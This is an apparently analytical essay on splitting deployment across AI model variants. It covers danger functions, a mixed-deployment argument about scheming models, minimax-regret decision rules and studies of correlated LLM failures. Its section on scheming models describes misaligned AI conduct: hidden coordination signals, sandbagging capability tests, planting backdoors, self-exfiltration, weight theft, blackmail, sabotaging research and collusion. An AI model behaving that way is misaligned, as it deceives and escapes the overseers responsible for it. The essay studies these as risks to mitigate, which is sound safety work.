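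Convex harms arise when people can repair or absorb a limited amount of damage. Suppose a faulty coding variant would introduce 1,500 serious security holes a week if it served everybody, and security teams can repair 1,000. At full traffic, 500 holes a week stay open, but at half traffic the variant introduces only 750 and the teams can repair them all. In the two-variant example, the expected number of open holes is 50 a week if one variant serves everybody and 5 if users are split. If the teams could repair only 100 a week, the figures would be 140 and 131, because even at half traffic a faulty variant would introduce far more holes than they could repair.

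Failures that happen together can also do more harm because they leave fewer substitutes. When one bank fails, its customers can go to another, but an economy struggles when many fail at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early survey of general-purpose AI models, warned that if several critical functions run on the same model, a weakness in it could disable all of them simultaneously, including the failsafes.

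At the convex extreme, serious harm occurs only if every component fails. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of an AI system in which three different models would all have to behave badly to cause a catastrophe. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% if their failures are independent and 10% if they always fail together. Developers can tolerate isolated failures in such a system if they monitor how often these occur and can show that they won't coincide. Showing this requires ruling out common causes, such as models that coordinate or one strategy that defeats several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to layered safety techniques, where strongly correlated failures make catastrophe much more likely.

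Concave danger functions can result from scale alone. Suppose each request to a faulty variant has a tiny, independent chance of leaking a secret, and the first leak does all the damage. If the variant would cause an average of λ leaks when serving all the traffic, the probability of at least one leak is:

*F*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−λ*x*)

This danger function gets close to 1 at full traffic only when λ is large. If λ is 0.1, the probability is 4.9% at half traffic and 9.5% at full traffic, so the function is nearly linear. Splitting users between A and B barely changes the overall risk, from 0.95% to 0.97%. But if λ is 10, the probability is 99.3% at half traffic and almost 100% at full traffic. Serving the faulty variant to half as many people then gives almost no protection, and the split raises the overall risk from 10% to 18.9%.

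The same fault can therefore have a linear danger function in a small trial and a concave one in a service with 100 million conversations a day. A mass-casualty event is the gravest example, since one user with working instructions for a pathogen could be enough to cause it. The formula also assumes that requests are assigned to variants at random. An attacker who can seek out the faulty variant may succeed even if it serves very little of the traffic (the bottom row of the table).

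One fault can cause several harms that depend differently on the share of traffic it affects. If a faulty coding variant can both overload security teams and leak a company's secrets, the developer has to add the two expected harms. Suppose the risk of overload follows the cubic function, while any faulty traffic is enough to cause the leak. If A and B each have an independent 10% chance of being faulty, splitting users evenly between them lowers the overload risk by 6.75 percentage points and raises the leak risk by 9. The split reduces total expected harm only if the overload would be more than a third worse than the leak.

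### Models that may be scheming

Cleo Nardo's *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025) applies the danger function to scheming models, which hide aims of their own. Here *x* is the proportion of deployed AI systems that are scheming. Nardo argues that if an honest minority could protect the developer from a scheming majority, the function is convex and the developer should mix its models. If a scheming minority could cause a catastrophe despite an honest majority, the developer should use only the model it trusts most.

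Nardo expects convexity to win, mainly because an honest model could reveal things that the others are hiding:

- **Signals.** Scheming models may coordinate through signals concealed in ordinary output. An honest model could point these out, and people could then use them to set traps.
- **Backdoors.** A hidden way into a program is hard to find but much easier to verify once someone has pointed to it, so people wouldn't have to take the honest model's word for it.
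- **Abilities.** Schemers may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. An honest model would do its best and so show the developer what models of that kind can do.

An honest model might help even if it can't prove that another model is scheming. If two models accuse each other of scheming, the developer can't tell which to believe, but it has evidence that at least one of them is scheming, and so a reason to spend more on safety.

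Nardo also lists ways in which a minority of schemers could do great damage. A scheming model could copy itself to an outside server, corrupt the data used to train later models, or plant subtle security holes. Nardo considers leaking secrets, blackmail and sabotaging research the strongest examples. Corrupting 5% of the work might ruin the result of some research projects. Nardo hopes that feasible safeguards could limit these dangers. The judgement that convexity dominates rests on comparing the two lists, not on measurement.

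In 2026, Nardo built a small mathematical model of the argument. A developer makes many AI models with a shared training process, and with probability *p* this process tends to produce schemers. Each AI model independently departs from the general tendency with probability *ε*. If *ε* is zero, all the AI models are alike, as in a single deployment. Raising *ε* makes them more diverse.

With a large number of models, the proportion of schemers is close to 1 − *ε* if the process tends to produce schemers, and close to *ε* if it doesn't. Nardo uses the danger function *c* × *x*^*η*. The number *c* is the probability of catastrophe when all the models are scheming, and the exponent *η* (eta) sets the shape: convex above 1, linear at 1 and concave below 1. The total risk is:

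Risk = *c* × [*p*(1 − *ε*)^*η* + (1 − *p*)*ε*^*η*]

To find out whether a little more diversity helps, differentiate with respect to *ε*:

d(Risk)/d*ε* = *c* × *η* × [(1 − *p*)*ε*^(*η*−1) − *p*(1 − *ε*)^(*η*−1)]

More diversity helps when this is negative, which means that:

*p*/(1 − *p*) > [*ε*/(1 − *ε*)]^(*η*−1)

Taking logarithms, and writing logit(*z*) for ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)], gives Nardo's condition:

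logit(*p*) > (*η* − 1) × logit(*ε*)

For a convex function, the right-hand side falls without limit as *ε* approaches zero, so a small amount of diversity always helps. The best amount is where the two sides are equal. With *p* = 0.1 and *η* = 3, that requires [*ε*/(1 − *ε*)]² = 1/9, so *ε* = 0.25. If *c* = 1, the risk falls from 10% to 5.6%. Beyond that point it rises again, and at *ε* = 0.5 it is 12.5%, worse than with no diversity at all. Milder convexity leaves much less to gain:

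| *η* (with *p* = 0.1, *c* = 1) | Best *ε* | Risk at the best *ε* | Expected proportion of schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 9.9% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 9.0% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.6% | 39% |

Nardo's conclusion that any diversity hurts when the function is concave is correct if *p* is at most ½. If the training process is more likely than not to produce schemers, diversity can help even with a concave function, because a model that departs from the general tendency is more likely to be honest.

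As the last column of the table shows, the developer lowers the risk of catastrophe at *η* = 3 only by accepting three times as many schemers on average, 30% instead of 10%. In Nardo's model, diversity comes from random departures, and when the training process is probably sound, most of them make a model worse. A developer that could make its models differ without making them worse on average would get a larger benefit from a smaller amount of diversity. For example, if *ε* were only 0.05 and the chance of a bad tendency fell to 5.6%, the expected proportion of schemers would stay at 10%, and the risk at *η* = 3 would be 4.8%.

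### Risk that no mixture removes

The 2025 essay includes an example with ten types of AI, one of which seems more trustworthy than the other nine. There is a 20% chance that all ten types scheme and a 20% chance that none does. In the remaining 60% of cases, the trusted type schemes with probability 10% and each suspicious type with probability 20%, independently of the others. The danger function is *x*⁵, which is strongly convex.

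If the developer uses only the trusted type, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. The best mixture gives the trusted type about 19% of the work and each of the others 9%, and lowers the probability to about 20%, a relative reduction of 23%.

Almost all of the remaining 20% comes from the case where every type schemes. Dividing the work differently among the ten types can't change that, because *x* is then 1 whichever types the developer uses. The mixture reduces the rest of the risk from 6 percentage points to about 0.1, so more diversity could help very little. To get well below 20%, the developer would have to make the shared failure less likely through better training, or limit what the models could do if they all schemed. If the danger function were linear, the mixture would raise the probability of catastrophe from 26% to about 31%.

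A mathematical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) produces a similar floor for AI systems that look for signs of trouble. If *N* systems make errors with variance *σ*² and any two systems' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is:

*σ*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

Adding systems shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change *r* × *σ*². With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand systems still have about half the error variance of one. Only systems whose errors are less correlated can lower *r* × *σ*².

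### Is the danger function really convex?

A commenter on *The Case for Mixed Deployment* agreed that mixing models is useful but doubted Nardo's explanation. The comment compares two options. In the first, all the models are honest or all are misaligned (having aims the developer didn't intend), with a 50% chance of each. In the second, an honest model takes a random half of all actions and a misaligned model takes the other half. The threat is that a misaligned model steals its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If theft would succeed 30% of the time when all the models are misaligned, then *F*(1) is 30% and the first option carries a 15% risk. The mixture is better only if *F*(½) is below 15%.

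The mixture gives the misaligned model half as many chances to act, but after talking to two researchers who study such attacks, the commenter suspected that this matters very little. If so, *F*(½) stays close to 30% and *F* is concave, unless the honest model acts to stop the theft. The commenter expected oversight to help more, because an honest model could oversee a misaligned one better than another copy of the misaligned one would, but was unsure whether this would halve the risk.

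The commenter favors using several models mainly because the developer can choose which model does which job, rather than dividing the work at random, and can stop using a model once evidence against it builds up. These advantages don't require *F* to be convex.

Nardo's honest minority prevents a catastrophe by noticing what the schemers are doing and telling someone. That is plausible for AI agents working on the same code inside a company. But if a developer divides a chatbot's users between an honest variant and a scheming one, the honest variant can't report the schemer's conversations because it doesn't see them. It limits the harm only by taking some of the traffic, and the danger function depends on the kind of harm, as it does for accidental faults.

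Nardo's calculation may also overstate the danger of mixtures, because it treats schemers of different kinds as being as dangerous as the same number of identical ones. Different schemers might want incompatible things or find it harder to coordinate, and either would reduce the danger. Another commenter suggested that models with similar aims might instead collude.

Nuclear security specialists had a similar dispute. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to a nuclear site can increase the risk it is meant to reduce, partly because each new guard could be working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the damage from a traitor depends on how many loyal guards there are. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the site is in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20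 shouldn't make much difference. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a disaster. The comparison is imperfect because hiring more guards strengthens a nuclear site, while splitting users among variants only divides the same traffic differently.

Bunn also showed how much the answer depends on the curve one assumes. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each further guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead had each further guard multiply the others' effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness rose far above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. With a factor of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there over the range of force sizes Bunn plotted. Bunn concluded that theory alone couldn't settle which curve was right and recommended collecting data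 from mock attacks.

Guessing the wrong curve can raise a developer's risk by more than guessing correctly would lower it. Suppose a developer believes that *η* is 3 in Nardo's model, which makes the function cubic, and chooses *ε* = 0.25. If it is right, the risk falls from 10% to 5.6%. If the function is actually linear, the risk rises to 30%. If these are the only two possibilities, the developer would have to be more than 82% confident in the cubic function for this much diversity to lower its expected risk. The error matters less with two equally risky variants, because an even split leaves the expected risk unchanged if the function is linear. But if the alternative is that any faulty traffic is enough to cause harm, the developer would still have to be at least 57% confident in the cubic function for an even split to lower its expected risk.

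The commenter proposed an experiment that could replace some of the guesswork. A team would solve programming problems using two capable models, each of which might be trying to plant backdoors. The team could stop using a model that behaved suspiciously, and would also win by proving that a model was misaligned. Researchers would measure how safe the team could be while completing a required amount of useful work, and compare the result with cases where all the models are honest or all are misaligned.

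## Is there a reason to split users when the risks have no known probabilities?

To calculate expected harm, a developer needs a probability for each fault, but tests often give only a range. Suppose that variant A causes between 4 and 6 harmful conversations per million and variant B between 1 and 11, and that the developer has no good reason to think some values in these ranges are more likely than others. B could cause fewer harmful conversations than A or many more.

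The economist Charles Manski has studied how to choose treatments under uncertainty since 2000. In a 2007 book and in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009), he argues that a planner who can't tell which of two treatments is better may have good reason to give each to part of the population. His planners are health agencies, school districts and judges. Applying his argument to language models is an analogy, with model variants as the treatments and users as the population.

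Manski's *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009) describes an invented disease called x-pox, which everyone catches and which kills anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. The agency can also hedge, which a single patient can't do, by giving each treatment to half the population, so that half are certain to live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

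### Three rules for choosing

The developer could assign probabilities anyway and pick the option with the least expected harm. If it uses the midpoint of each range as the expected rate, the rates are 5 per million for A and 6 per million for B. Every user moved from A to B then adds to the expected harm, so under this rule everyone should get A. When harm is linear in traffic, the rule always favours a single variant unless the expected rates are equal.

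A developer that won't assign probabilities can choose the split with the smallest worst-case harm. Economists call this rule maximin because they count benefits instead of harms. The worst-case harm is 6 for A and 11 for B. If a share *δ* of users gets B, the worst-case harm is 6 + 5*δ*, which is lowest when *δ* is zero, so everyone gets A again.

This rule can favour a split if the variants can't be at their worst at the same time. Suppose only two situations are possible. In the first, A causes 4 harmful conversations per million and B causes 11. In the second, A causes 6 and B causes 1. Giving B a sixth of the users limits the harm to about 5.2 per million in both situations, compared with a worst case of 6 for A alone. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) has a similar example in which an even split is best.

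Manski's argument uses minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. For each choice, the developer finds the largest regret it could suffer, then picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret.

### Deriving the split

Let *δ* again be B's share of the users. If A is the better variant, the regret comes from the users who got B, and the gap between the variants is at most 11 − 4 = 7 per million. If B is better, the regret comes from the users who got A, and the gap is at most 6 − 1 = 5 per million.

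Largest regret if A is better: 7*δ*

Largest regret if B is better: 5(1 − *δ*)

Giving B more users raises the largest regret if A is better and lowers it if B is better. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

7*δ* = 5(1 − *δ*)

*δ* = 5/12 ≈ 42%

The maximum regret is then 7 × 5/12, or about 2.9 per million.

| Choice | Harm at the midpoints | Worst-case harm | Maximum regret |
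|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 42% get B | 5.4 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Half get B | 5.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Everyone gets B | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Compared with giving everyone A, the split raises the harm at the midpoints from 5 to about 5.4 and the worst case from 6 to 8.1. But it also guarantees that the harm will be at most 2.9 per million higher than under the better variant, whatever the true rates are within the ranges.

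Manski gives the general formula. If A can be better by at most *M*_A and B by at most *M*_B, then:

B's share = *M*_B / (*M*_A + *M*_B)

Maximum regret = *M*_A × *M*_B / (*M*_A + *M*_B)

Both variants get some users whenever neither is certain to be better. If B's range were 7 to 11 instead, A would certainly be better, so *M*_B would be zero and everyone would get A.

The same formula works if the developer knows one variant's rate, as it might when deciding on an update. If A causes exactly 5 harmful conversations per million, and B could be better by up to 4 or worse by up to 6, B gets 40% of the users. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, applies this to drugs that companies have tested only at a high dose. In one of his illustrations, a patient's welfare is 1 with neither disease nor side effects and 0 with both. The high dose averages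 0.65, while the untested lower dose could average anything from 0.27 to 0.81. A public health planner using minimax regret gives the lower dose to 31% of patients, for a maximum regret of 0.12. A doctor with one patient can't divide the doses this way, so the best choice is the high dose, with a maximum regret of 0.17.

The split can be far from equal when one variant has had little testing. In the earlier case, where A had passed 30,000 simulated conversations and B 3,000, A could cause between zero and 50,000 failures a day and B between zero and 500,000. A could therefore cause up to 500,000 fewer failures a day than B, or up to 50,000 more. Minimizing the maximum regret gives B one user in eleven, about 9%, but the maximum regret is only slightly lower than if everyone used A, at about 45,000 failures a day instead of 50,000. B's share of users equals its share of the clean tests (3,000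 of 33,000) because, by the rule of three, each upper bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests. The split stays the same if the confidence level changes or if both bounds are widened by the same factor.

### How far the premises hold

The guarantee holds only if the true rates fall within the assumed ranges. Suppose the true rates are 5 for A and 50 for B, although B's assumed maximum was 11. With 42% of users on B, the regret is almost 19 per million, more than six times the guaranteed limit. Errors this large do happen, as when OpenAI's simulation underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

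Wider ranges are easier to believe but less useful. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) restates his law of decreasing credibility, that a conclusion is less credible when it rests on stronger assumptions. He also points out that decision theory considers only the possibilities the decision maker has listed. If B can fail in a way nobody has thought of, minimax regret gives no protection against it.

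A developer may be able to limit the possible difference in harm between variants without narrowing either range. If shared training makes the developer confident that B causes at most twice as much harm as A, then A can be better by at most 5.5 per million instead of 7 (when A is at 5.5 and B is at 11). B's share rises to 48% and the maximum regret falls to 2.6. The developer has to justify this assumption as carefully as the ranges.

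The figure of 5/12 also depends on harm being additive across users, which makes the danger function linear. If harm isn't additive, 5/12 is no longer the best split, but another split may be. In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (2005), Manski proved that, under mild conditions, minimax regret favours a split between two treatments even if welfare is a curved function of the average outcome.

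Minimax regret and expected harm can favour different choices. Suppose exactly one of A and B is faulty, and the danger function is √*x*, which is concave, where *x* is the faulty variant's share of traffic. Deploying only one variant has a maximum regret of 1, while an even split has a regret of 0.71 whichever variant is faulty, so minimax regret favours the split. But if each variant is equally likely to be faulty, the split raises expected harm from 0.5 to 0.71. If any faulty traffic is enough to cause the full harm, minimax regret no longer favours the split, because the split is then certain to cause the full harm.

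Manski also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Manski notes that a government could set different carbon rules for different households but couldn't confine the effects to those households, since they all share one climate. Tax advice from a chatbot mostly affects the person who asked for it, but a coding agent running A may build on code that an agent running B wrote. A's failure rate then depends on how many agents run B, so a range measured when A worked alone no longer applies.

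A second variant also needs testing and monitoring. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), Manski makes an exception to his result for large fixed costs. In the main example, the split lowers maximum regret by about 2.1 per million, from 5 to 2.9. If the second variant takes so much testing and monitoring away from the first that harm rises by more than about 2.1 per million, the developer should use only A.

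### Objections to minimax regret

Under minimax regret, the choice between A and B can depend on a variant that nobody will use. In the first of the two situations from before, A causes 4 harmful conversations per million and B causes 11. In the second, A causes 6 and B causes 1. The best split again gives B 5/12 of the users, or 42%. If the developer then trains a variant C that causes no harmful conversations in the first situation and 100 per million in the second, C is too dangerous to get any users, but it lowers the least harm achievable in the first situation from 4 to zero. The regrets there become 4 for A and 11 for B, while those in the second situation are still 5 and 0. B's share *δ* in the new best split satisfies 4 + 7*δ* = 5(1 − *δ*), so it falls from 42% to 8%.

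Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But C is arguably relevant, because it changes how much harm the developer could have avoided if it had known the true situation. Manski values maximum regret because it measures how much harm comes from not knowing. This argument is more convincing for a doctor choosing between existing drugs than for an AI developer, which can train another variant at any time and could change the split between A and B by doing so.

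Another objection is that the split depends only on the extremes of the possible rates. If B's upper limit rises from 11 to 23, its share halves to 21%, even if the developer thinks a rate above 11 is very unlikely. The rule can also give a large share to an option about which nothing is known. In an example from Manski, pupils under the existing curriculum complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades of high school. With an added preparatory programme, the average could be anything from zero to four. Minimax regret assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme.

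For hidden aims, this could lead to an even split. If tests can't rule out that only A has a hidden aim, or that only B does, each variant could be worse than the other by the full harm a hidden aim would cause. Each variant would then go to half the users, even if the developer had good but unquantified reasons to trust A more.

Defenders of minimax regret can point out that the other rules have similar problems. Minimising worst-case harm also depends on extremes, and it rejects any new option that could be worse than a well-understood old one. Minimising expected harm depends on the probabilities one assumes, and Manski notes that statisticians don't agree on which to assume by default. He adds that minimax regret has a political advantage, because people who disagree about how likely each possibility is may still agree on which ones are possible.

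These replies are strongest when the developer knows nothing about the probabilities, but it often knows something. Manski mentions a compromise in which the decision maker gives a range of probabilities and minimises the maximum *expected* regret. In the example with two situations (and no C), A and B have equal expected harm if the chance that A is better is 5/12. A developer that is sure the chance is higher, even if it doesn't know by how much, should give everyone A. The split is best only if the range includes values on both sides of 5/12. A developer that calls A the apparently best model may well be confident enough in it that this reason for splitting doesn't apply.

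### When the doubt comes from a small sample

A developer's ranges are wide partly because it has run too few tests, and Manski's argument is weaker for that part of the width. Manski considered a planner who knows how well an old treatment works and will get results from a randomised trial of a new one. The planner chooses a rule before the trial and judges it by its average regret over all the possible results. If welfare is linear, the minimax-regret rule gives everyone the new treatment if its success rate in the trial is above some threshold, and nobody if the rate is below it. The rule can split people between the treatments only when the rate is exactly at the threshold.

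The reason is that average regret is the same for a gamble and the equivalent split. For example, it is the same whether the developer gives B to 5/12 of the users or tosses a weighted coin that gives everyone B with probability 5/12. With a trial, random variation in the sample replaces the coin toss.

The split and the coin differ once regret is squared before averaging. Suppose A is better by 7 per million. The split always has a regret of 2.9, whose square is 8.5. The coin has a regret of 7 in 5 cases out of 12 and none in the others, so its average squared regret is 20.4. Average squared regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance, so this criterion penalises rules whose results depend heavily on luck. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) shows that minimising squared regret generally leads to splits even when sampling error is the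 only source of doubt.

In a hypothetical trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and no treatment as 0. The usual rule gives the treatment to everyone, but if one success had been a failure, it would give the treatment to nobody. The minimax rule for squared regret treats 54% of the population, or 46% if that one result changes.

This stability comes with a higher average regret. In a simulation where the treatment was truly better by 1 and the planner saw a single noisy observation, the usual rule led to the full regret of 1 about 16% of the time. With the squared-regret rule, the chance of a regret above 0.95 was 1.4%, but the average regret rose from 0.16 to 0.21. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the developer considers one large mistake worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

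For a developer with intervals like those from the simulated conversations, it therefore matters why the intervals are wide, because more tests would remove only the sampling error. Kitagawa and colleagues note that ordinary minimax regret can still favour a split based on sample data if the uncertainty that more data can't remove is large enough compared with the sampling error. The 9% share for B is only a rough guide because the calculation treated statistical bounds as firm limits.

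### Treating like users alike

A random split exposes people to different risks even though they don't differ in any relevant way. If the true rates are 4 for A and 11 for B, the 42% of users who get B face nearly three times the risk of the others. One can object that a developer ought to treat similar users the same way.

Manski replies that the planner does treat people equally before the draw, since everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment. He concedes that democracies usually want people to end up with the same treatment, as when people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same tax. But democracies also accept random tax audits and random selection for jury service, and the United States drafted men by lottery for the Vietnam War. Medical ethics allows randomised trials when nobody can say which treatment is better. Manski accepts that a society may still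 insist on the same treatment for everyone and give up the advantages of a split.

The comparison with medical trials is weaker if a chatbot's users don't know that it has several variants, because patients normally agree to join a trial after hearing about the uncertainty. Some harms also fall on people who never used the chatbot and weren't in the draw. And if a developer caps severe harm for each group of users, as Abbas and colleagues want, a fair draw doesn't justify giving some users a variant that exceeds the cap.

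Manski's health agency can't give a patient with x-pox both treatments, but a developer can draw a new variant for each of a user's conversations. Frequent users then all get B in about 42% of their conversations, so their risks are nearly equal after the draws as well as before them.

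## Do differently trained models fail on different things?

If two variants each have a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that both are faulty could be anything from zero to 10%, and the effect of splitting deployment between them depends on that chance. Researchers can't work it out from the separate failure rates, so they have to give both variants the same requests and see whether they fail on the same ones. Two models with the same fault will usually fail on many of the same requests, though this measurable overlap isn't quite the same as a shared fault.

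### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this question with N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s. Several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs every program on each input and uses the majority's output. If each program fails rarely and independently of the others, most of them will very rarely fail on the same input.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students didn't communicate, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent (recounted in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming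 with Coding Agents*, 2026). A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe the standard explanation, which comes from Eckhardt and Lee: some inputs are hard for everybody. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a program from a given development process fails on input *x*. Two programs written separately then both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is:

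P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[*θ*])². The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than they would under independence, even though no programmer copied from another. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.5% (0.02 × 0.5²), 50 times as often.

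Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to programs from two different processes, each with its own hard inputs:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A] × E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

If the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A low or negative covariance is therefore better for a developer that wants some variants to succeed where others fail.

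Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. They tested 23 models, running in five agent systems, in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the same 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

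Much of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the 15 launch conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different agent systems reduced the overlap only modestly. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. The experiment covers a single specification, and each configuration wrote only one program, so another run would give different counts.

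### What a majority vote gains

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. However, one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the 387 average, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting removes an outlier like that very well, but it can't help when two of the three programs share the circle mistake. The groups that did fail averaged 416 failures per million inputs.

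If each input went to one of the three programs at random, the groups of three would still average 387 failures. A developer that divides its users among variants therefore can't count on the improvement that voting brings.

How much of a vote's potential does correlation take away? Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For groups of the remaining programs, they divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have given:

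| Programs in the group | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Using different models gave nearly twice the benefit of repeated attempts by one model, but less than half the benefit expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompts hardly helped. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. The strongest pair of models reached 0.97, below the 0.98 scored by the best single model, GPT-OSS.

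The programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest input a problem allows. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance, compared with 72% on unusual inputs. This weakens the case for relying on a second variant in rare situations that the first one handles badly.

Programs can also share a mistake without failing on the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs. For one problem, 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it. Counting joint failures can therefore make models look more different than they are. The result is also limited because the researchers left out problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed.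 They didn't test the largest models either.

A developer with two variants may need only one of them to work, in which case the risk that matters is that both fail. Almeida and colleagues studied this risk in pairs of programs, using code generated by 14 language models and a large archive of programs that people wrote before such models existed. Pairing programs could improve reliability, especially when they came from different sources, but the gain depended on the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

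### Shared wrong answers

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, one can check whether they chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly with results from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

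Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. But models with no known connection could also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company to how often two models gave the same wrong answer. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. If this carries over to a developer's own variants, making them more accurate would make their remaining errors more alike.

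Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite, that stronger models had less correlated failures. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict. Weak programs often failed for the same simple reasons, such as running out of time, and the strongest models avoided those failures. In a multiple-choice exam, the questions that good models still miss may have a particularly tempting wrong answer. Or the official answer may be wrong, in which case accurate models would all choose the correct option and lose the mark.

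How much models' errors overlap also depends on which answers they can give. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a 2026 study of how models compare job applicants, found that strong models agreed on more than 75% of their joint errors when they had to choose a candidate, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the models could also decline to choose, agreement fell below the chance level of 33%. A figure from a test that forces a choice may not apply to an assistant that can refuse or ask for more information.

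Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see how such correlations affect applicants. Each of 20 employers picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have received none. In the simulation, about 20% received none, so using several models helped most of the applicants whom a single model would have rejected, but fewer than independent rankings would have helped.

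*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) gives a more favourable picture. It tests 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four ways of wording the prompt, and finds that the models resemble one another but few people get a bad decision from all of them. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat when the prompt changed. The paper concludes that real models lie between complete sameness and free variation, which is compatible with the simulated job market. The number of people every model rejects depends heavily on how many each model rejects by itself.

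### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Models can fail together because some questions are harder, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) went back to the two leaderboards to see how much of the correlation difficulty explains. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and measured how much more often models agreed than these estimates predicted. With difficulty included, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

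Low excess correlation doesn't prove that the models are diverse, because the method infers difficulty from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, almost no excess correlation remained, because questions that all of those models missed counted as hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which got these questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so no single number is the true excess correlation.

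A developer can estimate its risk without knowing why its variants fail together. If A and B both give a wrong drug dose, the error is just as dangerous when the question was hard. In the example with 2% hard inputs, the programs failed independently on each input, yet they failed together 50 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. The developer should therefore count joint failures on the requests it expects, without adjusting for difficulty. The cause matters if the developer wants to reduce the overlap, since training a variant differently may do little for requests that are hard for any model.

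### Predicting which models overlap

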